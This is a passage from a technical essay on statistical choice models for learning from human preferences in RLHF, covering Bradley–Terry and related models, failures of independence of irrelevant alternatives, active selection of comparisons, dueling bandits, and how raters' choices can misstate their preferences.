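| Thurstone | One of two options wins | Normal noise on each score |
| Plackett–Luce | A ranking of several options | A logit choice for first place, then another among the rest, and so on |
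| Rasch | One person passes or fails one item | A logistic function of the person's ability minus the item's difficulty |

If Thurstone's 1927 model and Bradley–Terry both give the better option a 73% chance of winning at a score gap of 1, then at a gap of 2 Bradley–Terry gives 88% and Thurstone 89%. Stanford calls the models practically similar for most applications, which is true for close contests, but they differ more when one option is far better. At a gap of 5, the weaker option wins about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 1,000 under Thurstone. A mistaken click on an easy pair therefore changes the fitted scores more under Thurstone's model.

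If e^score is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, the Plackett–Luce model puts A first with probability 4/7 and then B ahead of C with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 38%. The reverse ranking has probability 5%. Any two options in a ranking follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can split rankings into pairs. The lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* describe this as the good side of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because pairwise comparisons contain all the information.

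The Rasch model comes from educational testing, where it compares a person's ability with an item's difficulty. It also suits up-or-down votes on chatbot answers if leniency replaces ability and appeal replaces difficulty. A rater's odds of approving an answer are then e^(u + a), where u is her leniency and a is the answer's appeal. If she approves exactly one of two answers, A and B, with appeals a and b, the odds that she approved A are e^(u + a) / e^(u + b), which is e^(a − b). Her leniency cancels out, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula. Two votes by the same rater on answers to the same prompt can therefore be treated as a comparison whenever they differ.

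### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard argument against IIA uses an example in which half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, so the car and the bus have equal scores. The bus company then adds a blue bus, which is identical except for its colour and so has the same score. With three equal scores, the logit formula predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, so the share who drive falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A sensible forecast is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

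The error comes from assuming that the noise is independent. People's reasons for liking or disliking buses apply to both colours, but the model draws separate noise for the blue bus, as if a commuter who dislikes buses might still like a blue one.

Xu and colleagues make the same point about text with a model that guesses people's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs, then "dog" and "cat" each have probability 1/2. Under the logit formula, adding the answer "feline" reduces the probability of "dog" to 1/3, and having nine ways of saying "cat" reduces it to 10%. They argue that preferences over text can never satisfy IIA, because every message has others that are virtually equivalent to it.

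### Two groups that each obey IIA

IIA can also fail for a population even when it holds for every person in it. Suppose raters choose between a short answer, A, and a long one, B. Half the raters prefer short answers and pick A with odds of 9 to 1, while the other half prefer long answers and pick B with the same odds. Now suppose there is a second long answer, C, and every rater likes C exactly as much as B.

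| Raters | A when the set is A, B | A when the set is A, B, C | B when the set is A, B, C | Odds of A against B in the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like short answers | 90% | 82% | 9% | 9 to 1 |
| Like long answers | 10% | 5% | 47% | 1 to 9 |
| Everyone | 50% | 44% | 28% | 1.5 to 1 |

Adding C leaves the odds of A against B unchanged within each group. In the pooled data, those odds rise from even to about 1.5 to 1, because C takes most of its votes from people who would otherwise have chosen B. A logit model fitted to the pooled pairs would predict that A gets a third of the votes when all three options are available, but A actually gets 44%. As the two groups' tastes grow stronger, the shares approach the 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the bus example.

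### Repairs

The most direct fix, mentioned in Koyejo's slides, is to let the noise be correlated. With normal noise, the car's share rises from 1/3 when the correlation between the two buses is zero to 45% when it is 0.9 and 1/2 when it is 1. But this requires knowing or estimating a correlation for every pair of options, and a language model can produce far too many answers for that.

A mixed logit model represents the groups instead. It assumes that each person follows a logit model with their own scores, and that the population's choice probabilities are the average of individual people's probabilities. The table above is an example with two types of rater. In general, a mixed logit model satisfies IIA only when there is a single type. Xu and colleagues, who call this a soft choice model, write that it satisfies IIA, but the table is a counterexample. McFadden and Kenneth Train showed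 in 2000, in a paper on the CS329H reading list, that a mixed logit model can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes.

This flexibility requires better data. If each rater judges one pair, a 50–50 split could come from two opposed groups or from people who don't care. A second judgement from each rater helps distinguish the two. In the example, someone who picked A over B has a 90% chance of belonging to the group that likes short answers, so she will pick A over C 82% of the time. If all raters were indifferent, the figure would be 50%. Developers can only check this if the dataset records who made each comparison. It is easier to detect that tastes differ than to work out what each one is. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis argue that developers need preferences among three answers when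 they can't observe how raters differ.

Factor models replace a few fixed groups with a sliding scale, or several. An answer's score for a given rater is

quality of the answer + rater's taste × answer's style

and the model estimates all three numbers from the data. Two answers in the same style gain or lose together as the rater changes, so they compete mainly with each other, like the two buses.

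Stanford's *Aggregation*, Chapter 5 of the textbook, describes how Community Notes uses such a model, with an extra term for raters who approve of most things. Suppose 80% of raters lean one way politically (+1) and 20% lean the other way (−1). One note has quality 1 and no slant. Another has quality 0 and a slant of 2, so it scores 2 with the majority and −2 with the minority. The slanted note's average score is 1.2, higher than the neutral note's 1. Community Notes selects notes by the quality term alone, so it would choose the neutral one.

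In *Human Preference Models*, the second CS329H deck on choice models, Truong presents a related approach called the ideal point model. It places people and options in the same space, and each person chooses the closest option. Someone who wants an answer of about 200 words can then prefer it to both a shorter and a longer one. This geometry can let the model learn from fewer comparisons, but somebody has to pick a suitable measure of distance. Truong's formula adds the distance to the utility, but it should subtract it to match his description.

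A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, used here to make similar answers likely to have similar scores. The textbook's slides combine one with the Bradley–Terry formula. This method can learn scores that depend on an answer's features in complicated ways, and it also estimates how uncertain each score is. Computing time rises with the cube of the number of distinct answers, so ten times as many answers take about a thousand times as long. The method doesn't remove the IIA assumption, because every answer still has one score and the noise is still independent. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also discusses versions that do change the account of choice, covering people who can't tell close options apart and people with several conflicting utilities.

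### Does IIA matter if raters only see pairs?

RLHF developers can reasonably reply to the bus example that their raters never choose among three options. IIA concerns how the odds between two options compare across different sets. If every set has only two options, each pair appears in just one set, so there is nothing to compare. Xu and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of IIA, write that the flaw is "not pronounced" when developers fit a reward model to pairs and then optimize a policy against it.

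In the bus example, commuters choosing between any two of the car, the red bus and the blue bus would split evenly. The Bradley–Terry model fits these answers perfectly with three equal scores. The scores give a wrong prediction only when someone uses them to forecast a choice among all three.

The reply fails when raters choose among more than two answers. Xu and colleagues consider answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tends to answer briefly, GPT-4 adds more information, and most raters prefer GPT-4's answers. A reward model trained on pairs scores GPT-4's answers higher. But a reward model trained on choices from sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers can score GPT-3.5's answers higher, even when a large majority of raters prefers GPT-4's.

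Suppose raters choose the best of four answers, three similar ones from GPT-4 and a shorter one from GPT-3.5, and 70% of raters prefer the longer style. If their votes split evenly, each GPT-4 answer gets 23% and the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The logit formula then scores the GPT-3.5 answer 0.25 higher than each GPT-4 answer. Breaking each choice into pairs doesn't fix this, because a vote for GPT-3.5 counts as three wins over GPT-4, while a vote for a GPT-4 answer counts as only one win over GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 therefore wins 56% of the pairs between them. The same error can occur when image generators let users pick one of several pictures and some of the pictures look alike.

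Changing the training method can also expose the flaw. Inclusive learning trains a model to give each answer as often as people would choose it, instead of favouring the answer with the highest score. Xu and colleagues show that this can fail badly even when raters compare only two answers at a time.

The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when every comparison is between two options. IIA places no constraint on such comparisons, but the model still requires the odds of A against C to equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C. Suppose raters prefer two good but different answers, A and B, equally often, and a copy of A with one typo beats B 49% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, A should then beat the copy about 51% of the time, but nearly everyone who sees the two side by side will choose the clean one. If 98% do, that pair alone implies that the typo lowers the answer's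 score by 3.9 points, whereas the comparisons with B imply 0.04.

Correlated noise explains this too. Whatever a rater likes or dislikes about A, she also likes or dislikes about the copy, so most of the noise cancels and mainly the typo is left. Indiana University's *Random Utility Models*, a set of slides on Thurstone's model, illustrates the effect with two pairs that have the same average gap of 1. The model predicts that people choose the better option 69% of the time when the difference between the options has a standard deviation of 2, and 98% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.5.

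Pairs in RLHF data vary widely in how similar they are, since two answers from one language model may differ by a sentence or take opposite approaches. The developers' reply is therefore right about the bus example but doesn't justify the choice model in general. The choice model holds best when the answers differ by about the same amount in every pair.

### What pairs can and cannot show

Three answers to the same prompt make three pairs, but the Bradley–Terry model has only two independent score differences with which to fit the three preference percentages. Two of the percentages therefore determine what the third should be, and comparing that prediction with the observed percentage tests the model. Nine answers give 36 pairs and only eight independent differences. With two answers, the model can't be tested, because some score difference matches any percentage between 0 and 100. Many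 preference datasets have just two answers per prompt and one judgement of each pair, so they can't show whether the model fits any single prompt.

Enough pairwise judgements of three or more answers can reveal circular preferences and answers whose appeal depends on the rival. For example, a simple explanation may seem clear beside a muddled one but shallow beside a thorough one, so no fixed score describes it in both comparisons. The percentages show that fixed scores don't fit, but not whether the cause is the rival, a mixture of tastes or careless raters.

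Suppose half the raters judge carefully and the other half click at random. The careful raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, preferring A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and A to C 99% of the time. Across all raters, these figures become 70%, 70% and 74%. From the first two, the model predicts 84% for A against C, which is ten points too high. Developers would need about 300 judgements of each pair to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a discrepancy at the usual 5% significance level.

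### When the model fits, and what it learns otherwise

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset and ask when a Bradley–Terry model can match it. They prove that the model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers are independent, meaning that knowing which answer won gives no information about which one it beat. The reverse is almost true, in that whenever the model fits a set of preference probabilities, some dataset with independent winners and losers has those same probabilities.

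An answer's score in such a dataset is the logarithm of the ratio between how often it appears as a winner and how often it appears as a loser. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can meet the condition on purpose by drawing winners from a good source and losers from a bad one. Hugging Face did something similar for SmolLM3, using a large model's answers as winners and a small model's as losers. An answer that the large model gives 20% of the time and the small model 5% scores log 4, or 1.39. An answer that the large model gives 10% of the time and the small model 20% scores −0.69. The Bradley–Terry model fits these data perfectly even though no person has expressed a preference, so a good fit is not evidence that the scores measure what people want.

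Pukdee and colleagues also work out what training recovers when the model doesn't fit. Training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developers happened to collect. In the example with random clickers, equal numbers of each pair give predictions of 66%, 66% and 79%, and a gap of 1.30 between A and C. With the same rater opinions but ten times as many comparisons of A with B and of B with C as of A with C, the predictions are 69%, 69% and 83%, and the gap is 1.61.

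These theorems don't measure how well the model fits real raters' choices between chatbot answers. Other recent work is also mostly theoretical. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews results, mostly for very large numbers of options and comparisons. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that DPO relies on one specific model of human choice, and they extend the connection to other models. If their approach works in practice, developers who distrust Bradley–Terry could still train directly on comparisons.

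The textbook's own example also can't show whether a single-score model fits real raters' choices. The Chapter 2 slides apply three fitting methods to 200 simulated comparisons of 50 chatbot responses, and all three recover scores that correlate with the true ones. But the simulation gives every response a true score and adds 10% label noise, so it only tests whether the methods can find such scores when they exist.

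The same slides do teach calibration, a check that developers can run on ordinary data. Developers take all the held-out pairs in which the reward model gives one answer about a 70% chance of winning, and count how often that answer wins. Because the check groups many pairs, it needs only one judgement per pair. It can find errors that accuracy misses. In the example with random clickers, the model ranks all three answers correctly but predicts 79% where the true figure is 74%. A wrong model can still pass if errors in opposite directions fall into the same group and cancel.

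### How the textbook, slides and guide treat IIA

The textbook gives IIA the most attention. According to Stanford University, Chapter 1 also connects it to DPO and Elo ratings. The conclusion objects on ethical grounds that assuming IIA treats people whose preferences depend on context as irrational and may put overburdened users at a disadvantage. It leaves some remedies to future work, including mixture models that find hidden groups of users. Economists have used one such model, mixed logit, for decades, so the open problem is mainly how to make these models work for language models.

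The older CS329H slides contain most of the mathematics. Koyejo derives the logit formula from extreme value noise and tells students that correlated noise can fix its limitations, but he never mentions IIA or the bus problem. Truong lists "equivalent alternatives", which is the bus problem, among the subjects that the lectures don't cover. He does discuss choices that depend on context, with the partial rebuttal that a modeller can always add more context. By 2026 the Stanford course had a session titled "Random utility models and axiomatizations", which suggests that students now see both derivations.

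In his lecture on preferences, Lambert states the Bradley–Terry formula but doesn't mention IIA. The "independence" in his list of conditions is von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom about gambles. A practitioner who learns from this lecture will know that a single score is a simplification, but will have no particular reason to worry about near-duplicate answers when raters pick one of four.

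## Elicitation: choosing which comparisons to ask for

The scores a reward model learns depend on which pairs its developers ask people to compare. Human judgements are expensive, so developers have good reason to choose those pairs carefully. The theory of how to choose them starts from how much a single comparison changes an estimate.

### From one comparison to an update

Let y be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, and let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins. The logarithm of the probability of the observed result is

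y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

The probability p rises with A's score at the rate p(1 − p). When this factor multiplies the derivative of the expression above, everything cancels except

gradient for A's score = y − p

This is the observed result minus the predicted one. B's score has the same gradient with the opposite sign. The Elo rating update is one step along it:

new score = old score + step size × (y − p)

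Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0, so p is 0.73, and the rater picks B. With a step size of 0.1, A's score changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.73), or about −0.07, and B's rises by the same amount. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.85, and the model now gives A a 70% chance of being picked. On the chess scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, a step size of 0.1 is about 17 points, and A loses about 13 points.

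A constant step size gives recent results more influence than old ones, which suits chess because players improve and decline. Stanford University teaches that, for a fixed set of comparisons, the step size must shrink over time for the scores to settle at the values that best fit the data.

### Even contests and Fisher information

The gradient shows what to do with a result that has already come in. To judge a comparison in advance, developers need to know how sharply the data will distinguish the right score gap from slightly wrong ones. Differentiating y − p once more, with respect to the gap, gives −p(1 − p). Without the minus sign, this is the Fisher information of one comparison:

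information about the gap = p(1 − p)

An even contest, with p = 0.5, provides information of 0.25 about the gap, roughly 25 times the 0.01 from a contest with p = 0.99. Information from separate comparisons adds up, and the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred even contests give a standard error of 0.2, compared with 1 for a hundred contests at p = 0.99. About 2,500 contests at p = 0.99 would be needed to reach 0.2.

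Developers can learn more from each comparison by pairing answers with similar scores. Suppose a new answer has a true score of 3. Comparing it with another answer that scores 3 gives information of 0.25, while comparing it with one that scores 0 gives 0.05. Computerized exams use the same principle when they follow a correct answer with a harder question.

### Several unknowns at once

A reward model doesn't learn each score separately. It learns how much weight to give to features of the answers, and a comparison is informative about a feature only if the two answers differ in it. Let x be the list of differences between the two answers, one for each feature. The information is then a matrix, a square table of numbers, which adds up over the comparisons:

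I = sum of p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

Developers need a way to say which of two matrices is better. Stanford University teaches three criteria in its slides on elicitation:

- D-optimal design maximizes det(I), the determinant, which shrinks the overall volume of the region where the true weights plausibly lie.
- A-optimal design minimizes tr(I⁻¹), the sum of the variances of the estimated weights.
- E-optimal design maximizes λ_min(I), the smallest eigenvalue, which measures the information about whichever combination of weights is least certain.

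Suppose an answer's score depends only on its length and its accuracy. So far the developers estimate that length has no effect and that each point of accuracy adds 1 to the score. They have 4 units of information about the weight on length and 1 unit about the weight on accuracy. The table shows what one more comparison would do.

| Next pair | Chance that the favourite wins | det(I), higher is better | tr(I⁻¹), lower is better | λ_min(I), higher is better |
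|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Differs by 1 in length | 50% | 4.25 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Differs by 1 in accuracy | 73% | 4.79 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| Differs by 2 in accuracy | 88% | 5.68 | 0.95 | 1.42 |
| Differs by 6 in accuracy | 99.8% | 4.36 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

The only pair whose answers are equally likely to win is the worst choice on all three criteria, because it tests a feature that the developers already understand fairly well. In the best of the pairs that differ in accuracy, one answer is much more likely to win. A bigger difference in accuracy makes the result more predictable but also more dependent on the weight. These two effects balance at a difference of about 2.4 points, where the better answer wins 92% of the time.

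Stanford University tells students to measure "where uncertainty is highest" and presents comparing evenly matched options as the common principle behind the chapter's methods. This is right for estimating a single score gap but misleading for estimating the weights of a reward model. The matrix formula on the same slides is correct for both.

### Unsure model or undecided rater

A prediction of 50% can mean that the model doesn't know which answer people prefer, or that people really are evenly divided. More data helps only in the first case. Truong's 2024 lecture for CS329H, *Active Learning*, calls the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. One of the rules he teaches, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), separates them:

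information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a result is, and the averages are over all the models that fit the data so far. Suppose half of those models give A a 90% chance of beating B, and the other half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The comparison is worth the difference, 0.53 bits. If every model predicts 50%, the comparison is worth nothing, even though the result is just as uncertain.

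Keeping track of all plausible models is impractical for a large neural network. A more practical substitute in the same lecture is query by committee, in which developers train a few models and ask about the cases where those models disagree most.

Truong's case study is a simulated car that learns how to drive from people's choices between two short drives. The method, which Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published in 2017, picks the pair that is guaranteed to rule out the most candidate reward functions, whichever drive the person chooses. If there are 1,000 candidates and each answer rules out half of those left, ten questions are enough to narrow them to one. A question for which 90% of the candidates predict the same answer may rule out only 100. According to Stanford University, the car drove erratically before any questions, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.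 Those milestones aren't enough to tell how many randomly chosen questions the car would have needed.

### Finding a trade-off by binary search

Choosing good questions can help a great deal when there is only one unknown. Metric elicitation, which Koyejo developed with Gaurush Hiranandani and others, finds out how a person weighs one type of error against another. In *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, Koyejo begins by asking students to choose among three classifiers. The first raises false alarms in 90% of negative cases and misses 5% of positive ones, the second has rates of 50% and 1%, and the third 10% and 20%. The first is worse than the second on both counts, so the choice is between the second and third, and which is better depends on the application.

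Suppose the classifiers detect a disease that 100 of 1,000 patients have. The second produces 450 false alarms and misses 1 patient, while the third produces 90 false alarms and misses 20. A doctor who prefers the second accepts 360 more false alarms to avoid 19 misses, so she considers one miss at least as bad as about 19 false alarms. If she prefers the third, she considers one miss at most as bad as about 19 false alarms.

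Further comparisons narrow the range. Koyejo assumes that the person's measure of success is linear:

score = 1 − (a₁ × false positives + a₂ × false negatives)

The achievable combinations of errors form a convex region, and a linear score is highest somewhere on its edge. The search therefore only has to follow a curve along which the score rises to a peak and then falls. For a classifier that outputs the probability of illness, each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold above which the classifier flags the patient. The best threshold is a₁ / (a₁ + a₂), which is 10% for a doctor who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm.

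The developers can find her threshold by first showing her two classifiers with thresholds just below and just above 50%. These differ only in how they treat patients with about a 50% chance of being ill. She prefers to flag those patients, so her threshold is below 50%. She also chooses the lower threshold when asked about 25% and 12.5%, but the higher one at 6.25%. After these four questions, her threshold lies between 6.25% and 12.5%, so she considers a miss as bad as 7 to 15 false alarms. After ten questions, the range is about 0.1 percentage points wide. The number of questions grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the error the developers will accept.

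This works well because the curve is one-dimensional and the doctor makes no mistakes. If she answers each question correctly 90% of the time, all ten answers are right only 35% of the time, and one early mistake sends the search into the wrong half. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the figure to 75%, if her mistakes are independent, but takes thirty questions. Koyejo notes that versions of the method can handle noisy answers. But a chatbot can make far more than two kinds of error, and nobody has a complete list of them.

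### Learning while acting

The methods so far account only for the price of asking a question. That is reasonable for paid raters, who judge answers meant for somebody else. But when a company asks its users to choose between two answers, a poor answer wastes the time of someone who wanted help. The system then has to balance exploration (trying uncertain options) against exploitation (using options that already look good).

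In a dueling bandit problem, the system repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one the user prefers. *Action*, the chapter on decisions in Stanford's textbook, measures performance by regret, which is how far the system's choices fall short of always showing the best option. Suppose the best style of answer beats style X 60% of the time and style Y 80% of the time. If the system shows X and Y together, the strong regret is 0.3, the best style's win rate against the worse option, Y, minus 50%. The weak regret uses the better option, X, and is 0.1. Weak regret suits an interface where the user can ignore the worse answer.

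The chapter's simplest algorithm, the interleaved filter, picks a champion at random and compares it with every challenger. It drops challengers that are clearly worse and replaces the champion as soon as a challenger is clearly better. "Clearly" means that the observed winning rate differs from 50% by more than

√(4 × log(TK²) / t)

where K is the number of options, T the total number of comparisons planned, and t the number made so far between the two. With five options and 10,000 planned comparisons, the filter needs about 550 comparisons to drop a challenger that loses 80% of the time and about 5,000 to drop one that loses 60%. Four challengers of the second kind would need twice the whole budget. The algorithm comes with a guarantee that it errs at most once in T runs, and such a strong guarantee is expensive. It also assumes that the options have a consistent order, so circular preferences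 break it.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for clinical trials in 1933, usually adapts faster. At each step the system draws one set of scores at random from those plausible given the data, then acts as if those scores were correct. In the chapter's example, a user's taste is a single unknown number with an estimate of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The user's score for an item is this number multiplied by the item's feature, which is 0.5, 1.0 and −0.3 for the three items. Draws of 1.6 and 0.7 both favour the second item, while a rare draw of −0.1 favours the third.

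Draws are negative 0.8% of the time here, so the system tries the third item about once in 120 rounds. Earlier, with a standard deviation of, say, 1.2, it would have tried that item 16% of the time. Exploration therefore falls as the system learns, and nobody needs to set a schedule for it. The system never tries the first item, because one of the other two scores higher whatever the draw. For duels, the system can draw twice and compare the best option from each draw.

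Stanford's chapter also overstates the similarity between two methods when it says that "online DPO is essentially Thompson Sampling". Standard DPO trains one policy and doesn't keep a distribution over plausible scores, and the same chapter warns that Thompson sampling from a single estimate stops exploring too early. DPO's policy gives varied answers, but that variety doesn't measure the remaining uncertainty about the scores.

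### Experiments with language models

Most of the experiments on language models start with a large pool of prompts that already have answers, and the algorithm chooses which to send to raters. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) was an early attempt to do this for DPO.

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) applied D-optimal design to questions with several possible answers. Their method, Dope, works out how often to ask each question before seeing any answers. They also explain that random choice does badly when informative questions are rare. If only one of 2,000 questions is informative about some feature, 1,000 random picks miss that question about 60% of the time, whereas a design can include it as often as necessary.

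Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to DPO in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*. A language model has too many parameters to compute an information matrix over all of them, so they use only the features from its last layer and treat the policy's log-probabilities as linear in those features. ADPO chooses the next pair to ask about using the answers collected so far, while ADPO+ selects a training subset from comparisons that raters have already answered.

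Both teams compared their methods with random choice and with active preference optimization (APO), which selects the most uncertain prompts. Das and colleagues (2025) presented APO in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested two simpler designs. Kveton and colleagues also included the method from the early DPO paper, which selects the pairs whose estimated scores differ most.

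| Experiment | Source of the preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset | Simulated | Dope needs 150 questions to match APO's best result at 500 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset | Simulated | Dope needs 300 to match the closest rivals' best result at 1,000 |
| Kveton and colleagues, 65,536 pairs made from images | Simulated | ADPO+ needs fewer than 8,192 to match the largest error of random choice at 32,768 |
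| Kveton and colleagues, 5,000 Nectar prompts, Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 | Stored rankings | ADPO+ has the best loss and margin; no clear winner on accuracy |

The first three results look impressive, but they come from simulated raters that follow exactly the choice model the algorithms assume. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how well a small model ranked the answers, and left training reward models for language models to future work. The fourth experiment is closest to practice and has the weakest result. ADPO, the version that could save on raters, was among the best three of the five methods only at larger sample sizes. Kveton and colleagues suggest that accuracy shows no clear trend because many of the paired answers are of similar quality. Another likely reason is that their samples included up to about 4,000 of the 5,000 prompts, so the methods had little room to choose differently.

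Researchers also disagree about which pairs to ask for. The early DPO method selects pairs with large differences in estimated score, whereas *Reviving The Classics* (2025) recommends pairs with moderate differences that also cover a wide range of answers. The length and accuracy example supports the second view.

### Can good choices save 80%?

Stanford University's slides introduce elicitation with the claim that strategically chosen comparisons "can save 80% of annotation cost", but give no source for the figure. The closest result is the 70% saving that Mukherjee and colleagues found with simulated raters. Kveton and colleagues present ADPO+ as a way to save computing time. It needs all the labels before it starts, so the saving of more than 75% in the image experiment is not a saving on annotation. The Stanford slides wrongly describe ADPO+ as choosing from unlabelled pairs, which makes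 it seem to save on annotation.

According to the same slides, robots with pretrained visual representations need five to ten times fewer demonstrations, but this reduction comes from better features rather than better questions.

A saving of 80% means that one chosen comparison gives as much information as five random ones. For a single score gap, evenly matched pairs can save this much only if the random comparisons have an average information of 0.05, as when the favourite wins 95% of the time. If the favourite wins 73% of the time, evenly matched pairs can save at most 21%. Savings can be much larger when an important feature is rare in the pool. They can be smaller when random pairs already cover the features well, and Kveton et al. and Mukherjee et al. both note that random choice is hard to beat in that case.

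Costs don't fall in proportion to the number of comparisons either. If the chosen pairs are harder and take twice as long to judge, asking for a fifth as many saves 60% of the raters' time, not 80%. The developers also have to generate a larger pool of answers and compute the features. An 80% saving is therefore possible in favourable conditions, but a team shouldn't plan its budget around it.

### Why selection can disappoint

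Raters may give worse answers in close contests, but the information formula assumes that they take as much care over a near-tie as over an easy pair. If half of them clicked at random on near-ties, the information from an even contest would fall from 0.25 to 0.06, which is less than the 0.10 from a pair that careful raters decide 88% to 12%. An algorithm that seeks near-ties would then spend money on the least reliable judgements.

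Developers also buy comparisons in large batches, and can't update the model after every answer. If they take the thousand pairs with the highest individual scores, many may provide nearly the same information. The D-optimal criterion accounts for this overlap if developers apply it to the whole batch. In the earlier example, the first pair that differs by 2 in accuracy raises the determinant by 42%, but the tenth such pair raises it by only 9%. Methods like Dope, which choose all the comparisons in advance, suit batch buying best.

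A third problem is that pairs chosen because they were informative for one model may be about mistakes that its successor doesn't make. Even if the model hasn't changed, a selection rule that favours some pairs changes the final scores whenever the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly. A rule designed only for efficiency can also leave out some people's judgements.

Developers can guard against much of this by picking some of the pairs, perhaps a fifth, at random. The random pairs give a fair test of the reward model and remain useful for later models. Developers can also use them to check whether deliberate selection was worth the effort, by training one model on random pairs and another on the same number of selected pairs. Neither Kveton's nor Mukherjee's team ran that test with new human raters.

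### Who teaches the choice of questions

CS329H and its textbook cover this subject in the most depth. The textbook's route for practitioners skips the chapter on elicitation. Readers who follow that route learn Thompson sampling, which is useful to a company that experiments on its users, but miss the optimal designs that would help them decide which comparisons to buy.

Lambert's book approaches the problem through data collection. In the preference-data chapter on Manning's site, he again calls for comparisons between outputs of the model being trained. This narrows the choice of comparisons but doesn't tell a team which pairs to send to raters first. His advice on vendors and interfaces also helps more with buying data than with choosing it.

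The RLHF lectures in the Stanford reinforcement learning and language courses mostly take the comparisons as given and teach how to train on them. The rater biases covered in Zhao's annotation lecture matter whichever pairs a team selects. Students in reinforcement learning courses often study bandits as part of exploration, so many already know the mathematics needed to choose comparisons. One exercise would connect that mathematics to RLHF by giving students a pool of answers and a limit of 200 comparisons by real raters, and having them try to do better than random selection.

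## When choices misstate preferences, and whose choices are collected

A rater's choices can misstate her preferences. She may be tired or in a hurry, or pick an answer because it looks thorough, and the dataset stores her choice like any other. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) named this difficulty in *The Inversion Problem*. Developers want to know a mental state, such as what someone prefers, but they only have data on behaviour and must infer the mental state from it.

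### From behaviour back to preferences

In Chapter 6 of the CS329H textbook, Stanford University's *Whose?*, the problem appears as an inequality:

P(behaviour | mental state, context) ≠ P(behaviour | mental state)

Two raters may like an answer equally and still choose differently because one of them is in her seventh hour of work. If the dataset doesn't record how long each rater had been working, their choices look like a difference in taste.

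Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary smart pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist crisps when they are in front of her, so she keeps only a few small bags. She finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger ones, and she ends up eating far more crisps than she wants to. The Stanford textbook has a shorter version, in which the owner eats crisps out of habit and because they are there.

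More data of the same kind doesn't show why people made a choice. Suppose half of all owners love crisps and the other half eat them only because they are in sight. Both kinds eat crisps on 90% of the evenings when a bag is on the shelf. A thousand such evenings make it easy to predict tomorrow's snack but leave the two explanations equally likely. Shopping trips are more informative. If the first kind of owner buys crisps on 60% of trips and the second on 10%, three trips without crisps raise the probability of the second explanation to 92%.

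Shopping trips are a second source of evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend looking for behaviour that takes more thought, such as commenting on an article instead of clicking on it. Developers can also model the bias and correct for it. Search engines improved in this way after eye-tracking studies showed that people click on high-ranked results partly because of their position. Another option is to ask people under better conditions. A small survey can show how clicks relate to considered preferences for each kind of user and content, and developers can then apply the result to other users.

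These remedies depend on a view of what a real preference is. Kleinberg and colleagues take it to be what people would choose if they deliberated more, and they concede that nobody can measure this perfectly. Survey answers also depend on context, and someone may understate how much she enjoys crisps because she thinks she shouldn't. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that algorithms could serve as "thought partners" that help people reach a considered choice themselves. This respects differences between people better than a designer's guess would, although a thought partner can also steer their choices.

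Kleinberg and colleagues' strongest evidence from a working system is an audit of Facebook that Ludwig and Mullainathan helped run. Facebook's Feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, it ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers controlled for the user's interest in the content. Yet users told the researchers they valued both groups' posts about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show the same pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they engage with posts. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

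Raters who compare two chatbot answers probably think harder than people scrolling through posts, so the distortion may be smaller. But fatigue affects careful experts too. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. For RLHF, Stanford suggests giving more weight to consistent raters. That helps against random clicking, but it doesn't correct for a rater who consistently picks the longer answer.

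### Style control

Stanford University begins the first of its two sessions on the problem with style control, which estimates how much length and formatting sway people and removes that part from the scores. The method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(b − a + γ × z)

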